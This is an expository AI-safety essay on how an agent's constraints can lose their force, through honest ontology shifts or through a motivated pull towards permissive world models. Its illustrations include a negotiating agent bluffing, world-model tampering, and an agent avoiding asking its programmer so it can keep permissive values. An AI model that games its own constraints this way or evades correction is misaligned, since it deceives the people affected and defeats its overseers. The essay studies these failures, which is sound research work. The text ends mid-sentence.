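# Two ways an AI's constraints can dissolve: honest changes to its world model and the pull towards permissive ones

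## How a constraint depends on a world model

People who build AI systems often want to forbid some acts regardless of what they would achieve. A rule that does this is a constraint, such as "never deceive", "never coerce" or "never do harm". A goal, by contrast, ranks outcomes as better or worse, and a large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty. To obey a constraint, an AI system has to recognise which of its possible acts are deceptive, coercive or harmful. It does this with its world model, meaning whatever it uses to represent its surroundings and predict the results of its actions. The world model changes as the system learns, so the set of acts the constraint covers can change too, even if its wording stays the same.

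This could go wrong in two ways. The system might honestly improve its model and find that "deceive" no longer refers to what its designers meant. Or its objective might favour whichever model leaves the system more freedom. Writers disagree about which of these is the real danger, and some think it lies elsewhere.

### A negotiating agent with two models

Suppose a company has an AI agent negotiate with a supplier. The agent's designers forbid it to deceive, which they define as causing a false belief. The agent is considering whether to bluff by telling the supplier that a rival has offered a lower price, when no rival has.

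The agent has two candidate models of the negotiation. The strict model represents the supplier's beliefs. Run the bluff through it, and it predicts that the supplier will come to believe in a rival offer that does not exist. That is a false belief, so the constraint rules the bluff out. The permissive model predicts only behaviour: given what each side has said and offered so far, it forecasts what the supplier will say and offer next. It forecasts, perhaps quite accurately, that the supplier will respond to the bluff by cutting its price. But nothing in this model is a belief, so "false belief" matches nothing in it, the check for deception turns up no violation, and the bluff goes through. (The example assumes that a term with no match forbids nothing. Designers could choose the opposite default.)

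The evidence supports a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.8 in the strict model and 0.2 in the permissive one. The best permitted deal is worth 1 under the strict model and 3 under the permissive one, and the whole difference comes from being free to bluff. The agent, its models and these numbers are invented for illustration.

Many philosophers find the dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", too broad, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains. If Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis, the definition counts her as deceiving him, though she caused his false belief by accident. The traditional fix requires the deceiver to act intentionally and to know or believe that the belief is false. *Claude's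 Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, includes a condition about consent. It describes deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Anthropic does not list honesty among Claude's hard constraints, but wants it to work much like one.

These definitions are better than the crude one, but they depend more on the world model. An agent that applies them needs to represent not only beliefs but also intentions, consent and what a person would agree to if better informed. A new model might leave out any of these.

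### What the two models correspond to

Engineers build models of roughly both sorts. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and much else. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions, and then separates observation-space models from latent-space models. An observation-space model, like the permissive model, predicts the next observation from the history of what the agent has seen and done and the agent's next action. A latent-space model first compresses the history into an internal summary and then predicts how the summary will change.

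The strict model is a latent-space model in which part of the summary tracks the supplier's beliefs and the agent can tell which part. Ordinary training guarantees neither property. Zhu calls a summary "control sufficient" if an agent that uses it can earn as much reward as an agent that uses the full history. Such a summary can omit anything that makes no difference to reward. For example, one supplier might believe the bluff while another sees through it but gives in anyway. If both cut the price by the same amount and behave alike afterwards, an agent rewarded only for price can earn just as much without distinguishing between them, but the constraint depends on that distinction.

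An agent cannot easily avoid the problem by having no world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. They give the agent a series of either-or goals and infer from its choices how likely each change in the environment is. The recovered model is more accurate when the agent can handle longer goals and reaches them more reliably. If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, their bound guarantees that the estimated probability of a fifty-fifty event is within 0.1 of the true value. The theorem does not cover agents that optimise only for the immediate result of their next action.

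The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, which no negotiator does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that act partly at random, although the model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate. Neither result determines what the model has to contain. The original theorem is about how states follow one another, so if the states are offers and counter-offers, a model can satisfy it without representing beliefs.

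A model's ontology is the set of kinds of thing it contains. The strict model's ontology contains prices, utterances and beliefs, while the permissive model's leaves out beliefs. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) pointed out that a goal specified in one ontology may have no clear meaning in the one that replaces it, and called this an ontological crisis. Constraints face the same difficulty, because their terms also have to refer to something.

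Philosophers call this relation between a word and what it picks out reference, and they have long argued about what happens to it when theories change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Eliminative Materialism* contrasts light with demons. When physicists transformed their account of light, they still held that light exists and identified it with a form of electromagnetic radiation. Nothing in modern accounts of mental disorder corresponds to demons, so we now say that the word refers to nothing. Eliminative materialists, among them Paul and Patricia Churchland, argue that some or all of our everyday mental categories will also turn out to refer to nothing, and "belief" is their favourite example.

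That is a minority position, but it means that a competent learner might adopt a model that leaves out beliefs. The entry also describes a milder view, on which a category can pick out real things and still be useless to science, as the category of weeds is to botanists. The permissive model is easier to defend on this view. But if it leaves out beliefs because it forecasts well enough without them, the agent has not discovered that suppliers have no beliefs.

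### Three ways the bluff can become permissible

The agent might simply learn a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deception discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Carson, in which two hardened negotiators routinely misstate their limits. Each knows that the other does this, and each knows that the other knows. When one says "That is the highest I can go", the other does not believe him. Carson uses the case to argue about lying, but it also applies to deception, because no false belief arises and so neither negotiator has deceived the other. If the agent learns that its supplier ignores all talk of rival offers, and therefore stops counting the bluff as deceptive, it has applied its constraint correctly. It still uses the strict model and has only improved its estimate of what this supplier believes.

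A change of representation works differently. Suppose new evidence favours the permissive model and the agent adopts it for that reason alone. The agent has learned nothing about what any supplier believes, but bluffing is now permissible against all of them, including the trusting ones, because "deceive" no longer covers it.

Or the agent might move to the permissive model because that model allows better deals, even though the evidence still favours the strict one. People do something similar. *Wishful Thinking*, an economic model of the habit, treats people as choosing to believe what they would prefer to be true. In that model, evidence still limits what people believe, because the penalty for a belief grows the further it strays from what an objective observer would think.

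The example makes the line between learning a fact and changing a representation look sharper than it is. If the eliminative materialists are right, an agent that stops representing beliefs has learned that nobody ever had a false belief, and the constraint was empty from the start. Few designers would accept that the bluff is therefore fine. They would say they meant to protect whatever a bluff interferes with in the supplier, whatever the best theory calls it. Whether a new model has corrected the agent or removed the content of its constraint therefore depends partly on what the designers meant to refer to, so it can't be determined from the model alone.

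### A score for each model

A simple formula separates the honest process from the other one. Let the agent give each model a score and adopt the model with the higher score:

score = ln(credence) + w × (value of the best permitted deal)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and w is the weight the agent gives, when choosing a model, to what that model would permit. Innocent drift is the case where w = 0, so what the constraint covers changes only when the evidence favours a different model. Motivated pull is any case where w is above 0.

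| w | Strict model: ln(0.8) + w × 1 | Permissive model: ln(0.2) + w × 3 | Model adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | strict |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | −0.11 | strict |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.39 | permissive |

The permissive model starts behind by ln(0.8) − ln(0.2) = ln(4), or about 1.39. It gains 2w on the strict model because its best deal is worth 2 more, so it wins, against the evidence, once w exceeds ln(4)/2, or about 0.69. That figure is specific to this example, because w depends on the units in which the agent measures value. More informatively, the threshold rises as the evidence for the strict model gets stronger and falls as the gap between the two deals grows. With credences of 0.99 and 0.01, w would have to exceed 2.3. With the original credences but a gap of 20 instead of 2, a w of 0.07 would be enough.

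The pull can also matter when it isn't strong enough to decide the outcome alone. At w = 0.5 the agent keeps the strict model, but it would switch once its credence in the permissive model reached about 0.27, whereas at w = 0 that credence would have to exceed 0.5. A little honest evidence can therefore be enough to make the agent switch.

*Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2011) models wishful thinking with a similar formula, in which a person's belief in a state is proportional to its probability times e raised to (weight × payoff). Taking logarithms gives the same sum as above, and Mayraz calls a person whose weight is zero a realist. He interprets the payoff as acting like evidence. At the threshold in the negotiation, the prospect of a better deal has the same effect as an observation four times as likely under the permissive model as under the strict one. Mayraz cites a 1968 study in which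 people who had just committed to bet on a horse became more confident that it would win, though they had learned nothing new about it. His formula describes degrees of belief, whereas the negotiating agent adopts one world model outright.

Engineers have deliberately built this kind of bias into learning systems. In *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Hung and Hsieh (2022) trace the method to Kumar and Becker (1982). An agent that always acts on the most likely model sees only the results of the actions that are best under that model, so it can settle on a model that underrates the reward it could achieve. Kumar and Becker addressed this by favouring models that predict more reward. In Hung and Hsieh's version, the agent scores each model by its log-likelihood plus a weight times the highest reward the model predicts, then picks the model with the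 highest score. *Maximize to Explore* (2023) similarly scores each hypothesis by its value minus a multiple of its misfit to the data, which puts the weight on fit instead of reward.

In these algorithms the bias corrects itself. Kumar and Becker let the weight grow more slowly than the evidence, so the weight's influence fades. And if a model predicts too much reward, the agent acts on it, earns less than predicted and lowers the model's likelihood. The negotiating agent gets no such correction, because when it bluffs it wins a deal that really is worth 3. The strict model can regain probability only by predicting the supplier's conduct better, for instance when a supplier finds out about a bluff and walks away. If the two models predict conduct equally well, further evidence does not shrink the pull.

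### Where the distinction comes from

Naiff and Goel (2023) drew the distinction in *Low-impact agency*, a review of proposals for AI that completes its task while changing little else in the world. In many of these proposals, the agent maximises the value of the task minus a penalty for its impact. The agent has to calculate the penalty with its own world model, and Naiff and Goel saw two problems with this.

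One problem comes from refinement. As the agent learns more about the world, its notion of low impact may drift away from the human one. They note that this happens to people too: someone who loses their religious faith stops regarding private blasphemy as a high-impact act. (Believers and atheists would disagree about whether that change is a loss or a correction, which is the same difficulty that arose with "belief".) The other problem is tampering. A model in which the agent's acts have little impact lowers the penalty, so the agent has an incentive to change its model even if its real impact stays the same. In the negotiation, refinement corresponds to innocent drift, and tampering is a form of motivated pull in which the agent alters its own model because the change serves its objective.

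Naiff and Goel think, but do not prove, that an agent has a stronger incentive to tamper with its world model than with its reward. In reward tampering, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analysed in detail in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent shortcuts its reward signal instead of doing its task. This yields only a good signal, whereas a convenient world model also helps the agent get things done in the real world, as when the bluff wins a real contract. Naiff and Goel's view is plausible, but an agent with a distorted model usually does worse because it mispredicts its surroundings. The incentive should therefore be strongest where the distortion affects only what the constraint is about and leaves the useful forecasts intact, as in the permissive model.

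They describe the literature on both problems as "lacking", and their own discussion is a few paragraphs long. Their criticism applies to work on low-impact AI in particular; de Blanc had written about goals and changing ontologies twelve years earlier. They still consider the two problems as important as the questions that take up most of their review, which are how to measure impact and what to measure it against.

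## The view that honest learning alone can empty a constraint

On one view, innocent drift is enough to empty a constraint, even in an agent that is disposed to obey it.

De Blanc explains why designers would build agents that face ontological crises. Programmers who specify a goal by hand have to use a model they understand. An agent confined to that model will never be very capable, so they will want it to be able to adopt a better one. He gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it still has the same goal but no longer has an obvious way to tell which states would achieve it.

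Designers could avoid this problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. This approach looks even worse for a constraint, because if the rule covers only observed signs of deception, the agent can comply by deceiving undetected.

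### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc proposes translating the new model's states back into the old model's. Suppose the old model has a list of possible states and gives each a utility, a number for how good it is. De Blanc looks for a map, φ, from each new state to the old states it most resembles. To evaluate a new state, the agent finds the matching old states and uses their utilities. If φ sends a new state half to one old state and half to another, the agent averages the two utilities.

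He works this out for models with finitely many states. In such a model, a table Tˣ for each action x lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Another table, A, lists the probability of each observation in each state. The map φ should depend only on this structure, not on how the states are labelled. If the two models are identical apart from their labels, φ should pair each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so.

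To measure how well a map does this, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. He borrows from computer science the idea of bisimulation, in which each model can simulate the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one with φ, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that prediction back with ψ, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should lead to the same observations as the originals.

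"Close" here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution, Q, approximates another, P. It is the sum of P(i) × ln(P(i)/Q(i)) over all outcomes i. It is zero when the two are the same, and it grows when Q gives little probability to things that P makes likely. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the total to minimise is:

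mismatch = Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

De Blanc searched for good maps by hill-climbing, starting from random maps and repeatedly making small changes that reduced the mismatch. The mismatch formula includes neither utility nor anything about which acts are allowed, so an agent that used it would choose its translation as honestly as it chose its model.

### Four cells become five

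De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The table shows the best map from ten searches. The last column, which is not in his example, shows what the same map does to a constraint against standing in old cell 2.

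| New cell | Old cells it maps to | Value under the goal | Weight on the forbidden cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) and 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal carries over unchanged, since the right end of the new corridor maps to the right end of the old one. The constraint still covers new cell 2, but new cell 3 comes out as 0.503 forbidden, and it isn't clear what an agent should do with that number. A constraint has to give a yes or a no, whereas a goal can use fractions, because a state that half resembles a good one can be worth half as much. The constraint therefore needs a cut-off, which de Blanc's method doesn't provide. New cell 3 is forbidden if any substantial resemblance to old cell 2 is enough, but allowed if the match has to be nearly certain.

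With a cut-off of one half, which may seem natural, this map forbids the middle cell by a margin of 0.003. The corridor is symmetrical, so the map's mirror image fits exactly as well, but it gives the middle cell a weight of only 0.496 on old cell 2 and therefore allows it. An honest agent could end up with either map, depending on where its search started, and a less honest one could pick whichever was more permissive.

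De Blanc observes that his two maps nearly undo each other, though they do so least well in the middle. If the agent translates the new middle cell into the old model and back, it recovers the middle cell with a probability of only 0.276, and each neighbouring cell is a more likely result.

So far the constraint has only blurred at its edge, but it can lose more when the new model drops a distinction that the constraint relies on. In the earlier example, two suppliers respond to the bluff in exactly the same way, though only one believes it. The strict model has a state for each supplier, and the permissive model has a single state for both, so De Blanc's map has to divide that state between the two old ones. Any division reproduces the new model's predictions equally well, so the choice depends on the fit to the old model, which is best when the weights match the proportions in which the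 old model leads to the two states. If the old model leads to a fooled supplier three times as often as to one who isn't fooled, the new state is 0.75 forbidden.

It is 0.75 for every supplier, trusting or shrewd. The agent may therefore bluff no one if the cut-off is below 0.75, and everyone if it is above. Although the agent has translated its constraint as faithfully as the method allows, the constraint no longer depends on what the supplier believes.

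De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. He offered it to get others working on the problem.

### Diamonds in a world without simple atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, approaches the same difficulty through an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The obvious definition of diamond is carbon atoms each bonded to four others, but the designers may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and so what a carbon atom really is. The article calls this the problem of unknown substrate. Or the designers may know exactly what diamonds are but not how to find them in the agent's model, which the article calls the problem of unknown representation.

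AIXI has an extreme form of the second problem. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, and favours simple ones that have predicted them well. A program that predicts a webcam's output very accurately presumably contains something that stands for diamonds, but there is no general rule for finding it. Rewarding AIXI for seeing diamonds won't work either, because the agent can put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

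The article therefore considers a variant, AIXI-atomic, whose only hypotheses are universes made of classical atoms. In any such universe the agent can count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. If someone builds it with the physics of 1900 and runs it in the real world, experiments will reveal nuclei and quantum effects, which none of its hypotheses cont“ain. The simplest explanation available to it is a universe of classical atoms that contains an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. So the agent tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation.

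People would want the AI to conclude instead that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and to count those. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. That is slightly overstated, since de Blanc had already proposed one for small finite models.

Allowing the agent to believe in nuclei wouldn't help if its utility function still counted only fundamental carbon atoms. The agent would become almost certain that its universe contains no fundamental carbon, and in every such universe its score would be the same whatever it did. Only the remaining, extremely improbable universes would affect its choices, so according to the article it would behave identically to an agent that couldn't believe in nuclei.

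The result is worse if diamonds figure in a constraint. Suppose an agent has some other goal and is forbidden from any act with more than a 1% chance of destroying a diamond. Once it has discovered nuclei, it puts the chance that any act will destroy a diamond made of fundamental carbon far below 1%, so the constraint allows it to burn every diamond on Earth. This failure is probably harder to notice than that of a diamond maximiser that has lost track of diamonds and behaves strangely, because the agent still pursues its goal competently, now without the constraint.

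A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the whole problem is an artefact of the toy example. In the commenter's view, nobody should expect to write "diamond" or "programmer" into an AI by hand. The AI would have to learn what a programmer is from its perceptions, and it could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection, especially to AIXI-atomic, and it suits today's language models, which learned words like "deceive" from human writing. But it only works if the system relearns the concept instead of running its old check on the new model, and the examples it relearns from may fit several new concepts equally well. The commenter also accepts that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

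The problem can also arise without a revolution in physics. According to Arbital, an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learns anything new about what they are made of. The permissive model of the negotiation is also a more efficient representation, because it forecasts prices without the extra work of representing beliefs.

### New distinctions force new verdicts

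Even when rebinding works, someone or something has to settle cases that the old terms never covered. When the diamond maximiser learns about neutrons, it finds that some carbon atoms have two more than usual. These carbon-14 atoms form the same kind of bonds as ordinary carbon but are heavier. The agent's original goal doesn't specify whether they count towards diamond, because it was written without neutrons in mind.

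Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them. Chimpanzees have similar brain structures and some empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Someone could know every relevant fact about chimpanzee brains and still have to decide how to redefine "person" in terms of these parts, which would determine whether chimpanzees qualify.

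The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term model splintering for a change of model that leaves a once clear rule undermined or underdefined. Typically the rule can be extended in several reasonable ways, which agree about the old cases but disagree about new ones. He has since worked on the problem under the name concept extrapolation. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives a car in a slightly different colour as a trivial example, since it is obviously still a car. The most difficult cases are extreme changes of ontology, where "it's really not clear what to do".

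Richard Ngo's essay *Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives an example involving a constraint rather than a goal. Two people make significant sacrifices to avoid coercing others. Both then come to think of a person as made up of subagents that care about different things, such as career, relationships and morality. They must now decide whether it counts as coercion when one subagent pressures the others, for instance by making them feel guilty. One concludes that only coercing other people matters, and continues to force himself to do things. The other concludes that inner coercion is also wrong, and stops letting his moral subagent impose its will so much. They started with almost the same constraint and learned the same thing, but now follow different rules. The second has arguably weakened his constraint by widening it, because his moral subagent made him obey it.

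This is innocent drift with no AI involved, and similar cases are easy to construct for the other constraints. Ngo notes that research on conscious and unconscious processing has shown that "belief" covers several different things. Suppose a supplier consciously dismisses the bluff, but it still shifts his sense of a fair price. Whether he has been deceived depends on which of the concepts that replace "belief" the constraint refers to. For harm, Ngo mentions the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. If that is right, a person's distant future self is partly someone else, and helping people take risks with their own health starts to look like helping them harm another person.

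A constraint can also become useless by covering too much. Ngo imagines an agent that tries to avoid being exploited by refusing to bet. It can't easily keep this up once it understands that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet. "Harm" may have the same problem, since almost anything an agent does carries some small risk to somebody. Such an agent has to narrow its constraint or stop acting, and the evidence that exposed the problem doesn't determine what the narrower constraint should cover.

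### Whether a constraint can be rescued

People's values do seem to survive discoveries like these, since people went on caring about one another after learning that they are made of atoms. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* turns this into a principle, using the example of a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. The species could despair that real heat doesn't exist, or it could conclude that heat exists, that it consists of this motion, and that a warm summer is as good as it ever was. The article recommends the second response as a default. In its view, when something valuable turns out to consist of something else, we should value that something else in the same way.

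The principle applies quite well to constraints when the old term has a clear successor. If neuroscientists worked out what a false belief is in terms of brain activity, an agent could refuse to cause that activity. The principle is less helpful when there are several possible successors. The article says that rescue would be more complicated for a species that had always lumped together the heat of a fire and the "heat" of chilli peppers.

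The closest match is also not always the right one. Suppose people had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that the fluid itself was what was valuable. If they then learned that caloric doesn't exist, they shouldn't start valuing electricity because it is the closest thing to a fluid. The article suggests that they return to their original feelings about warmth and start again from there. De Blanc's method can't do this because it only looks for the best structural match between two models. An AI guided only by the definition "causing a false belief" can't do it either, because it has nothing more basic to return to. A language model that has learned from a great deal of human writing about honesty is probably better placed to do it.

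A deeper difficulty is that the principle is normative, and an agent can be consistent without following it. The article compares an agent that has stopped valuing warmth altogether with one that now values the motion of particles. Both are consistent, and neither wants to become the other. For someone still undecided, the article appeals to the intuition that it doesn't seem sensible to end up as an agent to which everything is worth zero. This intuition has some force for goals but much less for constraints, because an agent that drops a constraint still has its goals to pursue.

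The article's closest example to a constraint is Alice, who believes that property may change hands only by consent. She realises that her body constantly exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with the publicly owned air. She could give up on ownership, keep her rule and not worry about stray atoms, or work out a new rule from her intuitions about ownership and reward. Again, all three choices are consistent. Most people would tell Alice not to worry about the atoms, but they would be relying on a sense of what the rule is for.

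Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a different reason for optimism in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems with agents that are part of the world they reason about. They suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, so people can keep their values even when their understanding of the lower levels changes radically. This is a good answer to the diamond maximiser, whose designers mistakenly tied its goal to fundamental physics. It also applies to constraints, because deception and coercion are high-level notions that discoveries about quarks are unlikely to change.

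But beliefs and consent are also high-level notions, so a model that stops representing beliefs has changed at that level too. Demski and Garrabrant write in a footnote that they would also like to be able to say something about what happens to values when the high level shifts. The negotiating agent's change of model is a shift of this kind, which their account doesn't cover.

Ngo treats stability as a matter of degree: as people's ontologies improve, their values may converge or spread further apart. He has argued for the divergent end of the range in the case of morality. One of his examples suggests what makes a value stable. When a hedonic utilitarian, who wants as much pleasure in the world as possible, accepts Parfit's argument about personal identity, not much changes, because it never mattered to her whose pleasure it was. An egoist who accepts it has to start caring about people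 who are partly him. So a value is safer if it doesn't mention the thing that the new ontology breaks up. By that standard, constraints against deception and coercion are badly exposed. They depend on where one person ends and another begins, and on what each of them believes or agrees to. (A utilitarian has problems of her own if consciousness turns out to be an illusion, another of the shifts on Ngo's list.)

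### Whether learned concepts stay put

Honest learning could therefore empty a constraint, but whether it is likely to depends partly on how well concepts carry over from one model to another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which they are guaranteed to carry over. It considers two agents whose models make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers without observing them. In the strict model, the supplier's belief is a latent variable. Each agent's latent must account for everything that separate observations have in common, a condition called mediation. One agent's latent is guaranteed to be recoverable from any latent the other might use only if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that any one of the observations is enough to determine it.

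The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so it can be measured from either part, and once the temperature is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.

Redundancy is necessary because, with two observations, the other agent could use either one as its latent. Each accounts for what the two have in common, so a concept that is recoverable whichever one the agent uses must be recoverable from each observation alone. The supplier's belief fails this test if one of the observations is the price cut, because a supplier who saw through the bluff might have made the same cut. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a belief will translate into another model. Translation may still succeed, and Wentworth and Lorell think that people and AI systems do in practice converge on many of the same concepts.

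Researchers have been testing a strong version of that idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks develop increasingly similar internal representations as they become more capable. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compares language models with vision models and finds that the trend continues in newer models if the image captions used for the comparison are clean and informative. Other results depend on how similarity is measured. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models agree strongly about the overall layout of sentences in their representations and more weakly about which sentences are close neighbours. But *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes work by Gröger and colleagues, who corrected for model size and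 found that global similarity mostly stopped growing with scale while agreement about near neighbours kept growing.

These findings are compatible, since one is about how much models agree and the other is about whether agreement grows. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) traces much of the wider dispute to researchers using different criteria for alignment. For constraints, the local criterion probably matters more, because two models could agree that honesty and fraud are far apart and still disagree about whether a bluff belongs with lies or with ordinary bargaining.

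*Capsule Lens* (2026) tracks the internal directions that represent individual concepts in a language model through 200 steps of reinforcement learning. In one late layer, all the plotted concepts moved by between 0.018 and 0.033, where zero means no movement. That is very little, but the labelled examples are words like "breakfast" and "police", and the training was short and didn't involve a change of ontology. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) finds that a concept's representation changes with context while the relations among its different versions stay consistent. A check tied to one fixed representation could therefore fail even though the model had kept the concept.

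The closest experiment to a constraint under honest learning is in Shire and Kim (2026), *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained a simple detector to recognise harmful prompts from a language model's internal activity, and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Then they left the detector unchanged and replaced the language model with an updated version, in 18 tests on 16 public updates. The detector still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before. The usual score for this, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, never moved by more than 0.0058. But at the same threshold, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case.

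This resembles the corridor, where the map preserved the overall order of the cells and the problem was where to put the cut-off. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by half or more in only one, so ordinary updates made this detector stricter far more often than they made it more permissive. These results come from an outside detector applied to a model's activity, not from the model's own grasp of harm, so they are only indirect evidence about constraints, but they suggest that innocent drift needn't make constraints more permissive.

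AI systems also lose safe behaviour for reasons unrelated to what words refer to. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which further training on harmless data eroded a model's safety training. The paper is about dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A model could lose that tendency and still recognise a dangerous request. The loss would be innocent drift only if the model had stopped recognising the request as dangerous, and a rise in compliance doesn't by itself show that.

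## The view that an agent's objective pulls it towards permissive models

Honest learning can weaken a constraint even if nothing in the agent favours that result. But when an agent's beliefs affect what it is allowed to do, some beliefs serve its objective better than others, and it sometimes does better by not learning the truth. The most detailed case for this view comes from work on agents that learn their values while they act, much of it by Stuart Armstrong.

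Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers agents that learn values from instructions and feedback. Such an agent already has some values while it learns, and these affect what it is willing to learn. Armstrong calls it motivated value selection when an agent manipulates the learning process so that its current values partly determine its future ones. The agent could do this without hacking or lying, by taking its question to a particular person, waiting until that person was tired, or choosing its examples carefully. For instance, people react differently to diverting a train so that it kills someone than to pushing someone in front of it, so an agent could present whichever case gets the answer it prefers.

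Armstrong's agents are unsure what to aim at, while the negotiating agent is unsure what its constraint covers, but both can influence the belief that determines how they judge their actions.

### Cake or death

Armstrong took his main example from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake people cakes or kill them, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. If baking is right, each cake is worth 1 and each death 0, and if killing is right, those values are swapped. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before it acts, it can ask its programmer which is right, without penalty, and it will accept the answer.

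Suppose the agent judges its future acts by the values it has now. Those values are half-and-half, so one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up doing either, so asking is worth (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1. Not asking leads it to cause the three deaths, which is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem. Designers can correct it by making the agent judge each possible future by the values it would have in that future. A cake baked after the answer "cake" then counts as 1, and three deaths after the answer "death" count as 3. Asking is now worth 2, according to Armstrong's original blog post on the problem, *Cake, or death!*, so the agent asks.

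The correction fails once the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out from earlier conversations that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and will bake one, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay split evenly between cake and death, and it causes three deaths, which are worth 1.5. So the agent avoids asking, even though it knows the answer. If cakes had been the easy option, it would have been keen to ask, and would even have given up some value to get the answer.

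Some readers of a later post, *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death*, doubted that a competent reasoner could behave like this. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can't expect new evidence to shift them in a predictable direction, because if it could predict the shift, it should already have made it. A reply in the comments compares the agent to a child who knows that his mother will forbid him a cookie if he asks. He doesn't consider taking the cookie wrong until she forbids it, so he takes it without asking. In the words of the reply, "being told is not the same as knowing we would be told". The child's beliefs about what his mother thinks are accurate and consistent with Bayes' rule, but the rule doesn't stop him from treating the cookie as permitted until she speaks.

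### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's solution is to require of values what Bayes' rule already guarantees for beliefs about facts. Let C(u) mean that u is the correct utility function. His condition is that for every u and every action a,

E[P(C(u)) | a] = P(C(u))

In words, no action may change the probability the agent expects to assign to any utility function. He calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn. Asking a question may move its probability that "cake is right" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as it considers the two results equally likely. But if it already knows that the programmer would say "cake", it must value cake now, and it gains nothing by not asking.

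This condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is easy before it acts. While its values are still split evenly between the two, it plans to make three of whichever is easy, for an expected score of 1.5. A reliable source offers to tell it that "the moral value is the hard one". The agent would rather not hear this, because it would then have to make one of the hard thing, for a score of only 1.

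The condition doesn't prevent this, because the statement is symmetrical between cake and death. Before the agent learns which is easy, each still has a probability of one half of being right, whether or not it has heard the statement. What the statement changes is the probability that cake is right *given* that cake is easy, which falls to zero. Armstrong therefore requires the same equality conditional on any fact h:

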